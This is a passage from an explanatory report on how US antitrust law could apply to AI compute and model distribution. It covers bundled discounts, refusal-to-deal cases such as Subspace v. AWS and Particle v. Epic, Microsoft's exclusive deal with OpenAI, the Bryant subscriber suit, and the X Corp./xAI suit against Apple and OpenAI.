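| Total | $100 million | $90 million |

The customer pays $100 million for compute alone, or $90 million for compute and the cloud company's model together. To match this offer, a competing developer that sells no compute would have to pay the customer $10 million to use its model, because the customer would still owe $100 million for compute even if the model were free.

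The cloud company may still be making a good profit. If it spends $60 million to supply the compute and $4 million to run the model, it earns $26 million by selling the bundle for $90 million. That price would pass the usual test for predatory pricing because it is above cost.

The Ninth Circuit dealt with this problem in Cascade Health v. PeaceHealth (2008). Two hospital companies competed for ordinary care around Eugene, Oregon, but only PeaceHealth also offered the most complex treatments. It gave insurers larger discounts on all its services if they made it their only preferred hospital. The smaller company sued and won $5.4 million from a jury, trebled to $16.2 million. The appeals court threw out the award because the trial judge had let the jury find the discounts unlawful without comparing prices with costs. The appeals court also set out a discount-attribution test for such cases.

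Under this test, the court subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product on which the rival competes. It then compares the result with the defendant's average variable cost for that product, meaning the part of its cost that rises with each sale. In the example:

Effective price of the model = $10 million – $20 million = –$10 million

This effective price is far below the $4 million it costs to run the model, so the discount could shut out a developer that is just as efficient as the cloud company. Any discount above $6 million would fail the test because it would push the effective price below $4 million.

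A customer that spends $1 billion on compute saves $10 million from a discount of only 1 percent, which is enough to cancel the price of the model. Large cloud customers also commonly commit to spending a set amount over several years in return for lower prices. If the provider's own model counts towards that amount and a competitor's does not, the contract can work like the bundle in the example.

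The test uses average variable cost, which leaves out training costs because they do not rise with each sale. This weakness matters more for AI than for hospitals. If the discount were $5 million, the effective price of the model would be $5 million and the bundle would pass. A competing developer with the same running costs that matched this price would have only $1 million left towards training its model. A hyperscaler could therefore offer a lawful discount that prevented developers from ever recovering the cost of a training run.

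The hospital claimed attempted monopolisation, so besides an excessive discount it had to show a dangerous probability that the defendant would gain monopoly power. Amazon and Microsoft sell their own models, but neither is close to monopolising that market, and the leading developers are other companies. Google is a more plausible defendant because Gemini is a frontier model, though it too faces strong competitors.

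Some courts outside the Ninth Circuit have been easier on plaintiffs. In LePage's v. 3M (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania upheld a judgment of about $68 million over 3M's bundled rebates on tape and other products, without requiring proof that any price was below cost. A developer that can choose where to sue would benefit from suing there.

### Refusing to supply a rival

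Companies may generally choose whom they do business with, and even monopolists generally have no duty to help their competitors. The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. It then ended the pass and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of skiers fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and goodwill for no apparent reason except to weaken a competitor.

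*Trinko* narrowed this exception almost twenty years later. Federal law required the phone company Verizon to share its network with competing carriers, and a customer of one competitor sued, claiming that Verizon was slow to fill competitors' orders. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was giving up profit to hurt competitors. The Court also worried that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges would end up setting prices. It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

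A hyperscaler that had rented chips to a developer for years, then refused to do so even at the ordinary price, would resemble the ski company in Aspen Skiing, while one that had always kept its newest chips for its own models would resemble Verizon in Trinko. Current demand for compute makes the first case harder to prove, because a hyperscaler that turns away one developer can often rent the same chips to another customer and lose nothing. The developer would have a better claim if the chips stood idle or if the hyperscaler rejected a higher price than it was accepting from others.

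Rivals therefore try to keep their claims from being treated as refusal-to-deal claims by focusing on what the defendant did to its customers. Defendants argue that the claims are still about a refusal to deal. Koenig (2025), in *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall*, listed Apple, Google, Live Nation and CoStar among the companies that had tried this argument without success.

A dispute between the business software companies Celonis and SAP shows how the argument might work in AI. Celonis analyses how companies' internal processes run, using data that its customers keep in SAP's software. It says SAP has favoured its own product, Signavio, by making this data unreliable or too expensive for competitors to use. *Cracks in the Data Door*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that Judge Vince Chhabria treated the claim as one about SAP's limits on customers' access to their own data,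 though he may still apply the stricter refusal-to-deal rules after seeing the evidence from discovery. An AI developer could make a similar claim against a cloud company that charged customers heavily for sending their own data to an outside model.

A startup that has lost its access can also sometimes get past a motion to dismiss. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York let Phhhoto, a photo and video app, take its monopolisation claims against Meta to discovery. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Fend Off Social Networking Services Monopoly Claim* (2026) reports that the surviving claims concern three of the six injuries Phhhoto alleged, including Meta's decision to end the app's access to an Instagram tool for finding friends.

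### Subspace against Amazon Web Services

The closest existing case to an AI compute dispute is a suit by Subspace, a failed network company, against Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Subspace carried internet traffic along faster routes than usual, which is valuable for online games. To reach games that ran on Amazon's cloud, it needed to connect its network directly to Amazon's, an arrangement called peering.

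The law firm A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026) summarises the allegations of Subspace, which sued Amazon in 2023. Subspace's largest customer was Epic Games, which runs the game Fortnite on Amazon's cloud. When Epic Games wanted to use Subspace in more regions, including Europe, Amazon allegedly delayed the extra connections, eventually refused them, and steered Epic Games towards its own product, Direct Connect. Subspace said it lost the contract and had to dissolve.

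On December 22, 2025, Judge Tana Lin of the federal court in western Washington dismissed the antitrust claims but gave Subspace permission to revise them. She accepted one of Subspace's most difficult arguments, that Amazon's refusal to keep providing connections could be an unlawful refusal to deal under *Aspen Skiing*. The claims failed because of the markets Subspace had alleged.

The first market was cloud computing as a whole, which Subspace accused Amazon of trying to monopolise. Subspace alleged that Amazon had a 40 percent share in 2022. The judge held that this share did not show a dangerous probability of monopoly, because Subspace had not adequately alleged that Amazon's existing competitors would be unable to expand. If Amazon raised its prices and Microsoft or Google could quickly add capacity, customers would leave. She also found that Subspace had alleged only a general wish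 to monopolise, while the law requires a specific intent to do so.

A developer suing over AI compute might be able to fill this gap in Subspace's complaint by alleging that competing clouds can't expand quickly because chips, electricity and data centres are all in short supply. The defendant would point to the rapid growth of cloud spending and to newcomers such as SpaceX. That growth shows that the industry can expand, but if most of the new capacity is sold before it opens, a customer unhappy with Amazon may still be unable to switch to another provider.

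Subspace's second market covered a single supplier, and consisted of services that speed up network traffic on Amazon's cloud. The Ninth Circuit allows such a market only under conditions that it set in Epic Games v. Apple (2023). The plaintiff must show that:

- customers generally do not know about the restrictions when they choose the main product;
- high information costs stop them from working out its lifetime price;
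- switching to another supplier would be expensive;
- the ordinary evidence about substitutes does not contradict the proposed market.

Judge Lin accepted that leaving Amazon would be expensive, but Subspace had not adequately explained why customers couldn't work out their lifetime costs, or said enough about possible substitutes. A company that built its product on one provider's AI service would face the same test. Large business customers often compare providers and negotiate terms, so they may have trouble arguing that they did not know what they were buying.

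Subspace's claims for tortious interference survived. Tortious interference is a state-law wrong in which one company improperly disrupts another's business relationships, and a plaintiff can usually prove it without defining a market. A successful plaintiff can recover damages, but not the treble damages available under the federal antitrust statutes, and the judge has less reason to order a change that helps other competitors.

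*Subspace files third amended US antitrust complaint against Amazon Web Services* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, reports that Subspace filed a new complaint on January 21, 2026. It alleges that Amazon refused peering to Subspace and similar companies in order to drive them out. Amazon again moved to dismiss, and Subspace opposed the motion in April. By then it was arguing for a narrower market, hosting real-time competitive multiplayer games, according to MLex's *Subspace says Amazon must face US antitrust claims over cloud computing* (2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported as of December 2026. The decision will be relevant to AI because hosting large training runs is a similar kind of market, a demanding use of the cloud that only some providers can serve well.

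### Particle Health against Epic Systems

Particle Health did better with a similar complaint about lost access. It sued Epic Systems, which makes the most widely used medical records software in the United States and has no connection with Epic Games. The judge's opinion in *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corp* (Buchwald, 2025) sets out Particle's allegations. Epic Systems launched a "payer platform" in 2021, which lets health insurers collect and analyse large numbers of medical records. Particle entered the same business two years later and relied on records stored in Epic Systems' software.

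In March 2024, Epic stopped answering record requests from 34 of Particle's customers, about a fifth of the total. Particle says Epic then offered to restore their access only if they left Particle. One customer, the healthcare analytics company XCures, moved to another supplier and soon got its access back. Epic also began to review each new Particle customer, and approvals that had taken less than two days often took more than a month. Particle's revenue fell to about a third of what it had projected.

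Epic said it acted because some of Particle's customers were obtaining records by falsely claiming to be treating patients, a reason that a court could take seriously. Carequality, the organisation whose rules govern these exchanges, investigated for months and found that two of the three customers had made improper requests. It put Particle under extra supervision for six months, but also told Epic to adopt clear criteria for its reviews. A hyperscaler that cut off a developer would very likely give a similar reason, such as security or misuse of its service.

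On September 5, 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald provisionally accepted that payer platforms are a separate market, because Particle had plausibly alleged that insurers could not meet the same needs with other software. Particle put Epic's share at over 90 percent, which was enough at this stage to infer monopoly power. As MLex's *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed* (2025) reports, she also found enough in the complaint to infer that Epic's actions were uneconomic. Similar conduct was decisive in *Aspen Skiing*, where a company gave up business in a way that made little sense unless it expected to gain from a competitor's weakness.

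Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) lists the claims that survived: monopolisation, attempted monopolisation, monopoly leveraging (using power in one market to gain an advantage in another) and tortious interference with contract. Particle's section 1 claim, that customers who gave in to Epic's pressure had in effect agreed with it to restrain trade, did not survive. Buchwald found no facts showing that any customer shared a commitment to such a scheme, and the only customer Particle named was not an insurer.

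By the reasoning in this part of the ruling, a developer whose customers leave under pressure from a hyperscaler may have only a section 2 claim unless it can point to an actual contract or promise. The customers it lost would also need to be in the market it had alleged. Most of the 34 customers that Epic cut off were not insurers, a mismatch that Buchwald noted several times.

The judge also had doubts about the market. The companies disagreed about whether their products performed the same basic functions, which she called "frustrating". She wanted limited discovery on who the customers were, what each product did and what alternatives existed, and said she might then reconsider the claims. Brendan Keeler, a health data specialist quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*, wrote that "market definition is the whole ballgame (for now)".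 The companies were soon arguing about whether wider discovery should go ahead at the same time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*, Particle accused Epic of stalling, while Epic said that doing both at once would cause "chaos".

Particle and Subspace were both small companies that lost access to a larger company's network they depended on. The market share each alleged probably explains most of the difference in their results. Particle could point to a new product that only two companies sold. Subspace had to choose between a huge market in which Amazon had 40 percent and a tiny one of Amazon's own customers.

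### The missing AI case

As of December 2026, no small developer or independent cloud company appears to have brought an antitrust suit over AI compute. Companies with complaints about cloud contracts have more often taken them to regulators. Fear of losing a supplier is an obvious explanation, and Subspace had already closed when it sued. Particle still needed Epic's records when it sued, but Carequality's rules limited what Epic could do and gave Particle somewhere to appeal. AI developers have no comparable organisation to stop a cloud company from cutting their supply.

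An independent cloud company would depend less on a hyperscaler's goodwill, though not always. CoreWeave, for example, has sold much of its capacity to Microsoft. An independent company would also have a more direct claim against a bundle that tied compute to a hyperscaler's other services, because it could lose compute business to the bundle.

Either plaintiff would first have to credibly estimate the defendant's share of frontier-scale compute, for which there is no public count. It could base its complaint on outside estimates of chip purchases and data-centre capacity, and a judge who accepted the narrower market might let the case proceed to discovery on that basis. But if the estimates showed three or four hyperscalers of similar size, each would have too small a share for a monopolisation claim, even if all of them were equally unwilling to supply a small developer.

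## Exclusive deals between model developers and cloud companies

A plaintiff can challenge an exclusive contract under Section 1 of the Sherman Act without proving that anyone holds a monopoly, which removes one of the biggest obstacles to a claim over compute. Section 1 does require an agreement, but the developer and the cloud company have signed one and often announced it. The dispute is then mostly about how much business the contract closes to competitors, and for how long.

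### How courts judge an exclusive contract

The leading case is Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal (1961). A Florida power company agreed to buy all the coal for a new generating station from one supplier for twenty years. Before the first delivery, the supplier backed out, arguing that the contract violated antitrust law, and the power company sued. The lower courts sided with the supplier because the contract covered a very large part of the coal burned in peninsular Florida. The Supreme Court instead compared the contract with the output of the roughly 700 mining companies that could have supplied the station, and found that it tied up less than 1 percent.

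Under *Tampa Electric*, a court identifies the product and the area where buyers can practicably look for supplies, then asks whether the contract closes a substantial share of that market to competitors. It also considers the strength of the two companies and the likely effects on competition, now and later. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year coal contract because it closed off only a tiny share of the market and a power company has good reason to want a steady supply.

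The Supreme Court did not set a percentage for how much of a market an exclusive deal must close to rivals to be illegal. In its 2001 Microsoft decision, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. said that section 1 of the Sherman Act usually requires roughly 40 or 50 percent, a little above the figure many other courts use. It added that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate section 2 even if they close a smaller share.

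An exclusive contract does less harm if the buyer can easily leave it, because competitors can bid for the business again. In Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco (1997), Gilbarco, a maker of petrol pumps, supplied only distributors that carried no competing brand. The policy covered about 38 percent of the market, but the Ninth Circuit threw out a jury verdict against Gilbarco, partly because most of the distributors could leave on sixty days' notice.

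The right to leave an exclusive deal matters less if leaving would badly hurt the customer's business. Dentsply, a maker of artificial teeth, had more than three-quarters of sales in its market and would not supply dealers that added competing brands. The dealers bought order by order and could have stopped at any time, but they would have lost their best-selling products. In 2005 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held the policy illegal.

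The same court later upheld a verdict for a rival in ZF Meritor v. Eaton (2012). Eaton dominated the market for heavy-truck transmissions and signed contracts of at least five years with all four truck makers in North America. The contracts offered rebates to truck makers that met targets for the share of transmissions they bought from Eaton. These targets ranged from 70 to 97.5 percent, so none of the contracts was fully exclusive. Eaton eventually paid $500 million to settle. The case is a useful precedent for AI, where large minimum purchases are now more common than promises to buy from nobody else.

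Anthropic's spending commitments to Amazon and Google would still be hard to attack on these grounds. Spread evenly over their terms, they come to about $11 billion a year for Amazon and $17 billion for Google, together around 4 percent of current worldwide cloud spending. The two contracts would reach 40 percent of a market limited to AI compute only if that market were about a tenth the size of the whole cloud market, and it is probably much larger. Anthropic also buys from both companies and from SpaceX, so it has not promised exclusivity to any of them.

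A plaintiff might get further by pointing to the combined effect of every hyperscaler's contracts. In *Standard Oil of California v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court condemned exclusive contracts with petrol stations that covered only 6.7 percent of sales in the western states, partly because the other large oil companies used similar ones. Courts have rarely gone that far since *Tampa Electric*, but they have not abandoned the idea that similar contracts can together close a market even if no single contract would.

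### Terms that the FTC's staff described

The best public account of these contracts comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. In January 2024 it ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their deals. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By then the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers.

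| Term | What the staff described | How it could affect competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Spending commitments | The developer must spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud | Other clouds cannot compete for that spending |
| Exclusivity | Some contracts limit where a developer can buy compute or which clouds can offer its models | Other clouds lose a customer or a popular product |
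| Control | The investor has rights, which vary by contract, to be consulted about some of the developer's decisions or to restrict them | The developer may be less free to work with other clouds |
| Information | The investor can see sensitive technical and business information | The investor's own AI teams may learn things that other developers cannot |

The staff also warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers, for technical as well as contractual reasons. A developer that has spent a year adapting its training software to Amazon's or Google's chips can't move it quickly, even if the contract lets it leave. A plaintiff could use this to answer a defendant that relied on *Omega* and pointed to a short notice period.

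The staff did not conclude that any contract was illegal, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report. Much of the report's description is general because the contracts are confidential. A competitor could cite the report to make a complaint more plausible under *Twombly*, but would need discovery to prove what a particular contract required.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI contract

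Microsoft's contract required OpenAI to get its compute from Microsoft and kept OpenAI from selling its models through any other cloud company. Microsoft gave up these two rights at different times.

| Period | Where OpenAI could buy compute | Which clouds could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2025 | Microsoft, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception | Microsoft |
| January to October 2025 | Other clouds, if Microsoft chose not to supply the new capacity itself | Microsoft |
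| October 2025 to April 2026 | Any cloud | Microsoft, except for certain products |
| Since April 2026 | Any cloud | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Microsoft's first |

Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) traces the relationship to Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in 2019. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020. Microsoft told shareholders in its 2024 annual report that Azure, its cloud service, "powers all of OpenAI's workloads".

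Microsoft had exclusivity over OpenAI's compute until January 2025, when it exchanged this for a right of first refusal. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025), OpenAI joined SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme, signed multi-billion-dollar contracts with CoreWeave, and finalised a deal with Google in May. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI made its $250 billion purchase commitment.

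Other clouds still could not sell ordinary access to OpenAI's models. When Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in their own relationship had changed. According to the version Microsoft published, Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the model keeps no record of earlier requests. Much business software uses models this way. These requests had to run on Microsoft's servers even if the customer came through Amazon.

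The restriction lasted two more months. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", so new products reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

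Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that Amazon began offering OpenAI models in a preview the next day. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that Oracle's customers would soon be able to pay for OpenAI models with money they had already committed to Oracle's cloud. Google began offering them on October 21, which put OpenAI on all three large American clouds.

Google Cloud launched OpenAI's models only for invited customers, who could use them for development and internal testing but not in finished products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Google still advertised the launch. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* called Google Cloud the only hyperscale cloud with "all three leading closed source LLMs", meaning the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

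### Why the exclusivity ended

Commercial pressure explains most of this. OpenAI needed more compute than one supplier was providing, and Amazon was willing to invest so much that Microsoft's remaining rights became very inconvenient. Longtime Microsoft reporter Mary Jo Foley pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google before the April amendment, so the amendment was partly updating the contract to reflect existing arrangements.

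Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products. Microsoft would have had less bargaining power if it had expected a court to strike down the exclusivity.

The threat of legal action may still have played a part. The FTC's staff published its report four days before Microsoft loosened the compute restriction in January 2025, though the companies must have been negotiating for much longer. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract. A developer that depends on its supplier can use antitrust law as a bargaining threat without filing a complaint.

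The private suits were probably less important. Customers sued Microsoft over the exclusivity in October 2025, nine months after it began to loosen. When the last of the exclusivity ended in April 2026, their case and Elon Musk's antitrust claims were both still awaiting rulings. Neither company mentioned litigation in its announcement, although companies seldom admit that a lawsuit has changed their behaviour.

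### Who an exclusive deal shuts out

A hypothetical example shows why the smaller developers did not sue. Suppose one developer has 50 percent of all chatbot use but buys only 15 percent of AI compute, because other companies buy a lot of compute for other work. In two contracts with a hyperscaler, the developer agrees to buy all its compute there and gives that hyperscaler the exclusive right to sell its model to cloud customers.

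The compute contract closes only 15 percent of demand to competing clouds, so a court would probably uphold it. The licence looks more serious because it stops those clouds from selling the model that accounts for half of all chatbot use. But if three-fifths of that use is on the developer's own website or app, only the other two-fifths could have gone through a cloud, and the licence affects 20 percent of all chatbot use (two-fifths of 50 percent). The plaintiff would try to define the market as only models sold through clouds, where the affected share could be far higher.

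Neither contract directly shuts out a smaller developer, which can still rent compute from every cloud, including the ones that have just lost a large customer. Clouds that cannot offer the popular model also have a new reason to promote the smaller developer's model. Something like this probably helped Anthropic, whose sales through the cloud companies grew quickly while Amazon and Google could not sell OpenAI's models. A smaller developer that gained from a contract in this way has no antitrust injury.

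A contract would hurt a smaller developer if it promised the cloud company's chips to a single rival. If the largest developer had reserved 40 percent of the world's frontier-scale compute for five years, a smaller developer that could not find enough chips could sue over the shortage the contract created. The cloud company would reply that it built the capacity only because the customer had promised to pay for it, and the court would have to decide whether a shorter or partial reservation would have been enough to justify building it.

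When a developer promises to buy from only one cloud, it most directly harms competing clouds. Amazon and Google lost business through Microsoft's contract, but both could negotiate with OpenAI instead of suing. CoreWeave may have gained from the arrangement because Microsoft was a major customer. The developer could also sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts (1968) that signing an illegal agreement does not automatically bar a company from suing over it. But a developer in OpenAI's position would be suing its main investor and supplier.

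Musk is the exception among competing developers. In July 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that he appeared to be the only private litigant with a broad antitrust challenge to the alliances among the large AI companies. The other possible plaintiffs are customers, and a group of them brought the most direct challenge to the compute restriction.

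### Bryant v. Microsoft

On October 13, 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, but not OpenAI, in federal court in California on behalf of everyone in the same position. Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Microsoft supplied OpenAI with compute while competing with it through its own AI assistant, Copilot. It alleges that Microsoft could limit OpenAI's output by withholding compute, and that this raised prices and gave Copilot time to catch up.

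The complaint relies heavily on two price comparisons. When DeepSeek set off a price war in early 2025, OpenAI allegedly charged 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors per token, the small unit of text that developers pay for. After OpenAI began buying compute from Google in June 2025, its token prices fell by as much as 80 percent. The lawyers call this a "natural experiment" that shows what the restriction had cost.

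The experiment has some problems. Microsoft had loosened the restriction in January, and OpenAI had signed with CoreWeave before the Google deal, so Microsoft could ask why prices did not fall sooner. DeepSeek's arrival could also explain the cut. The plaintiffs also paid for monthly subscriptions, not tokens. All eleven reported paying $19.99 or $20 a month, whether they joined in February 2023 or April 2025, so the subscription price did not fall when token prices did. They therefore have to argue that they got worse service for the same money, with slower responses and delayed features, which is much harder to quantify.

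The plaintiffs asked for treble damages and an order barring Microsoft from restoring the restriction. Mealey's, in *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025), reported that they also wanted "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, a remedy that would have gone well beyond the contract.

Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case or send it to private arbitration. At a hearing in April 2026, its lawyers called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The argument draws on two lines of Supreme Court precedent. Illinois Brick v. Illinois (1977) generally lets only direct buyers recover damages under federal antitrust law, and OpenAI, not the subscribers, bought compute from Microsoft. Under Associated General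 Contractors v. Carpenters (1983), judges consider how direct the injury is, how speculative the damages are, and whether someone else is better placed to sue.

TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'* describes Microsoft's other main arguments. Microsoft argued that the contract concerned cloud services, while the subscribers claimed harm in a different market, consumer AI, and that OpenAI alone set the subscription price. It also denied that the contract was the kind of agreement between competitors that courts condemn without weighing its benefits. The subscribers emphasized the rivalry between Copilot and ChatGPT, but Microsoft pointed out that the contract was between a supplier and its customer, which would put it under the rule of reason.

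Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in late September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. He had already doubted the arbitration argument at the April hearing, asking why OpenAI's terms of use should govern a claim against Microsoft. The headline implies that part of the suit survives, but that part must rest on other law and can no longer lead to treble damages under the Clayton Act.

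A competing cloud company would avoid most of the arguments that Microsoft made against the subscribers. It would have lost OpenAI's business directly, in the same market that the contract restricted, and would not need to show how a shortage of compute affected the price of a chatbot. It would still have to prove that OpenAI's purchases were a large enough share of demand. A smaller developer's position would be more like the subscribers', because the contract restricted sales of compute, while the developer competes in selling models.

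An antitrust claim over Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI would now be mainly for damages, since Microsoft has given up the exclusive rights that an injunction would have ended. Federal law allows four years to sue for antitrust damages. The last of the restriction on where OpenAI could buy compute ended in October 2025, so a cloud company that lost OpenAI's business because of it has until about October 2029 at the latest to sue.

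## Musk's companies against OpenAI and Apple

On August 25, 2025, two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp. and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) makes the chatbot Grok. The suit has gone further than any other competitor's antitrust suit against a frontier developer. It concerns distribution, specifically ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, rather than compute.

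### What the companies alleged

In June 2024 Apple and OpenAI announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, so that people could send it questions through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) calls this an exclusive arrangement between two monopolists. It puts Apple's share of smartphones at 65 percent, OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80 percent or more, and the share of xAI's Grok at only a few percent.

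Their main theory concerns user data. Users' prompts help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. As the only chatbot built into the iPhone, ChatGPT would receive billions of prompts from hundreds of millions of phones, and its competitors, without those prompts, would fall further behind.

The two companies also accused Apple of ranking competing chatbots lower in its App Store and delaying reviews of their apps. MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) notes that they complained in particular about Apple leaving X and Grok out of the store's "Must Have" section.

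Musk's companies explained Apple's motive for helping OpenAI by pointing to "super apps", which combine messaging, payments, shopping and other services in one program that works on any phone. Someone who did everything through a super app could easily switch to a cheaper phone. Musk's companies want to build one around Grok, and they argued that Apple protected the iPhone by holding back the chatbots that might power such apps. The Justice Department had made a similar argument in its 2024 suit against Apple.

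The plaintiffs relied on the 2001 Microsoft decision and asked for treble damages and a permanent injunction, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). An order that opened the iPhone to other chatbots could have helped every smaller developer.

Apple and OpenAI answered that the deal was never exclusive. Apple called it "expressly not exclusive" and said it planned to work with other chatbots, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). It also argued that the plaintiffs were in effect demanding that Apple partner with every chatbot on the market, whatever its quality or safety, and that antitrust law does not require this. OpenAI accused Musk's companies of trying "to give their business grievance a legal patina", according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over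 Apple agreement* (2025).

### From filing to Apple's exit

The plaintiffs chose Fort Worth partly for its speed. Judge Mark Pittman kept the case there in October 2025, though he told all the companies they should move their headquarters to the city if they liked litigating there so much. MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025) reported that he put the trial on his docket for the four weeks from October 19, 2026, only fourteen months after the complaint.

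In a brief order on November 13, 2025, Pittman refused to dismiss the case and warned against reading his decision as a judgment on the merits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). He thought summary judgment would be a better stage for deciding the disputed issues, as MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.'s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reported. Unlike the judges in the Subspace and Particle cases, Pittman did not explain which allegations were good enough, so his order is of little use to other developers who want to know whether a similar complaint would survive.

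Discovery was bitter, and by late January 2026 the docket had more than 135 entries. The plaintiffs demanded OpenAI's source code, saying they needed it to rebut any claim that Apple could not technically have added Grok. OpenAI offered not to use its code to make that argument, but the plaintiffs rejected the compromise. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request in his *Order* (2026). He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, though he remarked that it "certainly would be of great interest to Plaintiffs".

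In a February brief, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of destroying evidence by running its business on messaging apps that delete messages automatically. The brief relied on a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who said that Musk had set messages between them to disappear within a week. This is an opponent's accusation, and the witness now works for OpenAI. But the plaintiffs need xAI's internal records to show how much the iPhone deal harmed them, and OpenAI said that xAI had not yet produced any records about the training data it claimed to have lost.

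In May 2026, Pittman's court refused to make Apple search chief executive Tim Cook's files but allowed the plaintiffs to obtain those of its head of software, according to Law360's chronology of *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

On September 14, Musk's companies asked Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple but kept their monopolisation claims against OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, pointed out that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The next day, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Pittman ordered the parties to give him a copy to read in private. He then ruled that OpenAI could not have it because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI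 (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

Pittman's ruling is weak evidence about what Apple gave up in the settlement. If Apple had agreed to add Grok to Siri, the settlement would seem relevant, because OpenAI could have used it to show that its own contract had never kept Grok out. But Pittman may have thought that a promise made in 2026 proved nothing about a contract signed in 2024.

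Apple's exit left OpenAI more exposed to damages. In an antitrust conspiracy, each participant is liable for the whole loss, and a participant that pays cannot make the others contribute. If a jury found that the deal had cost Musk's companies $1 billion, the judge would triple that to $3 billion, subtract whatever Apple had paid, and order OpenAI to pay the rest.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a later ruling on the merits or of a trial, which had been scheduled for October.

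### How strong the theory is

Apple's alleged 65 percent share of smartphones is enough for a court to take a monopoly claim seriously. OpenAI's alleged 80 percent depends on what counts as a chatbot. Google answers many questions with AI at the top of its search page, and Meta and Microsoft have put assistants inside their existing products. If a court counted those, OpenAI's share would fall. Monopoly power also has to last, and competitors have won users quickly. Fortune (2025) noted that the DeepSeek and Perplexity apps had both reached first place in Apple's store, which also undercuts the claim that Apple rigged its rankings for ChatGPT. DeepSeek got there in January 2025, only weeks after ChatGPT arrived on iPhones. Musk's companies could reply that a week at the top of the download chart is not the same as a lasting share of use.

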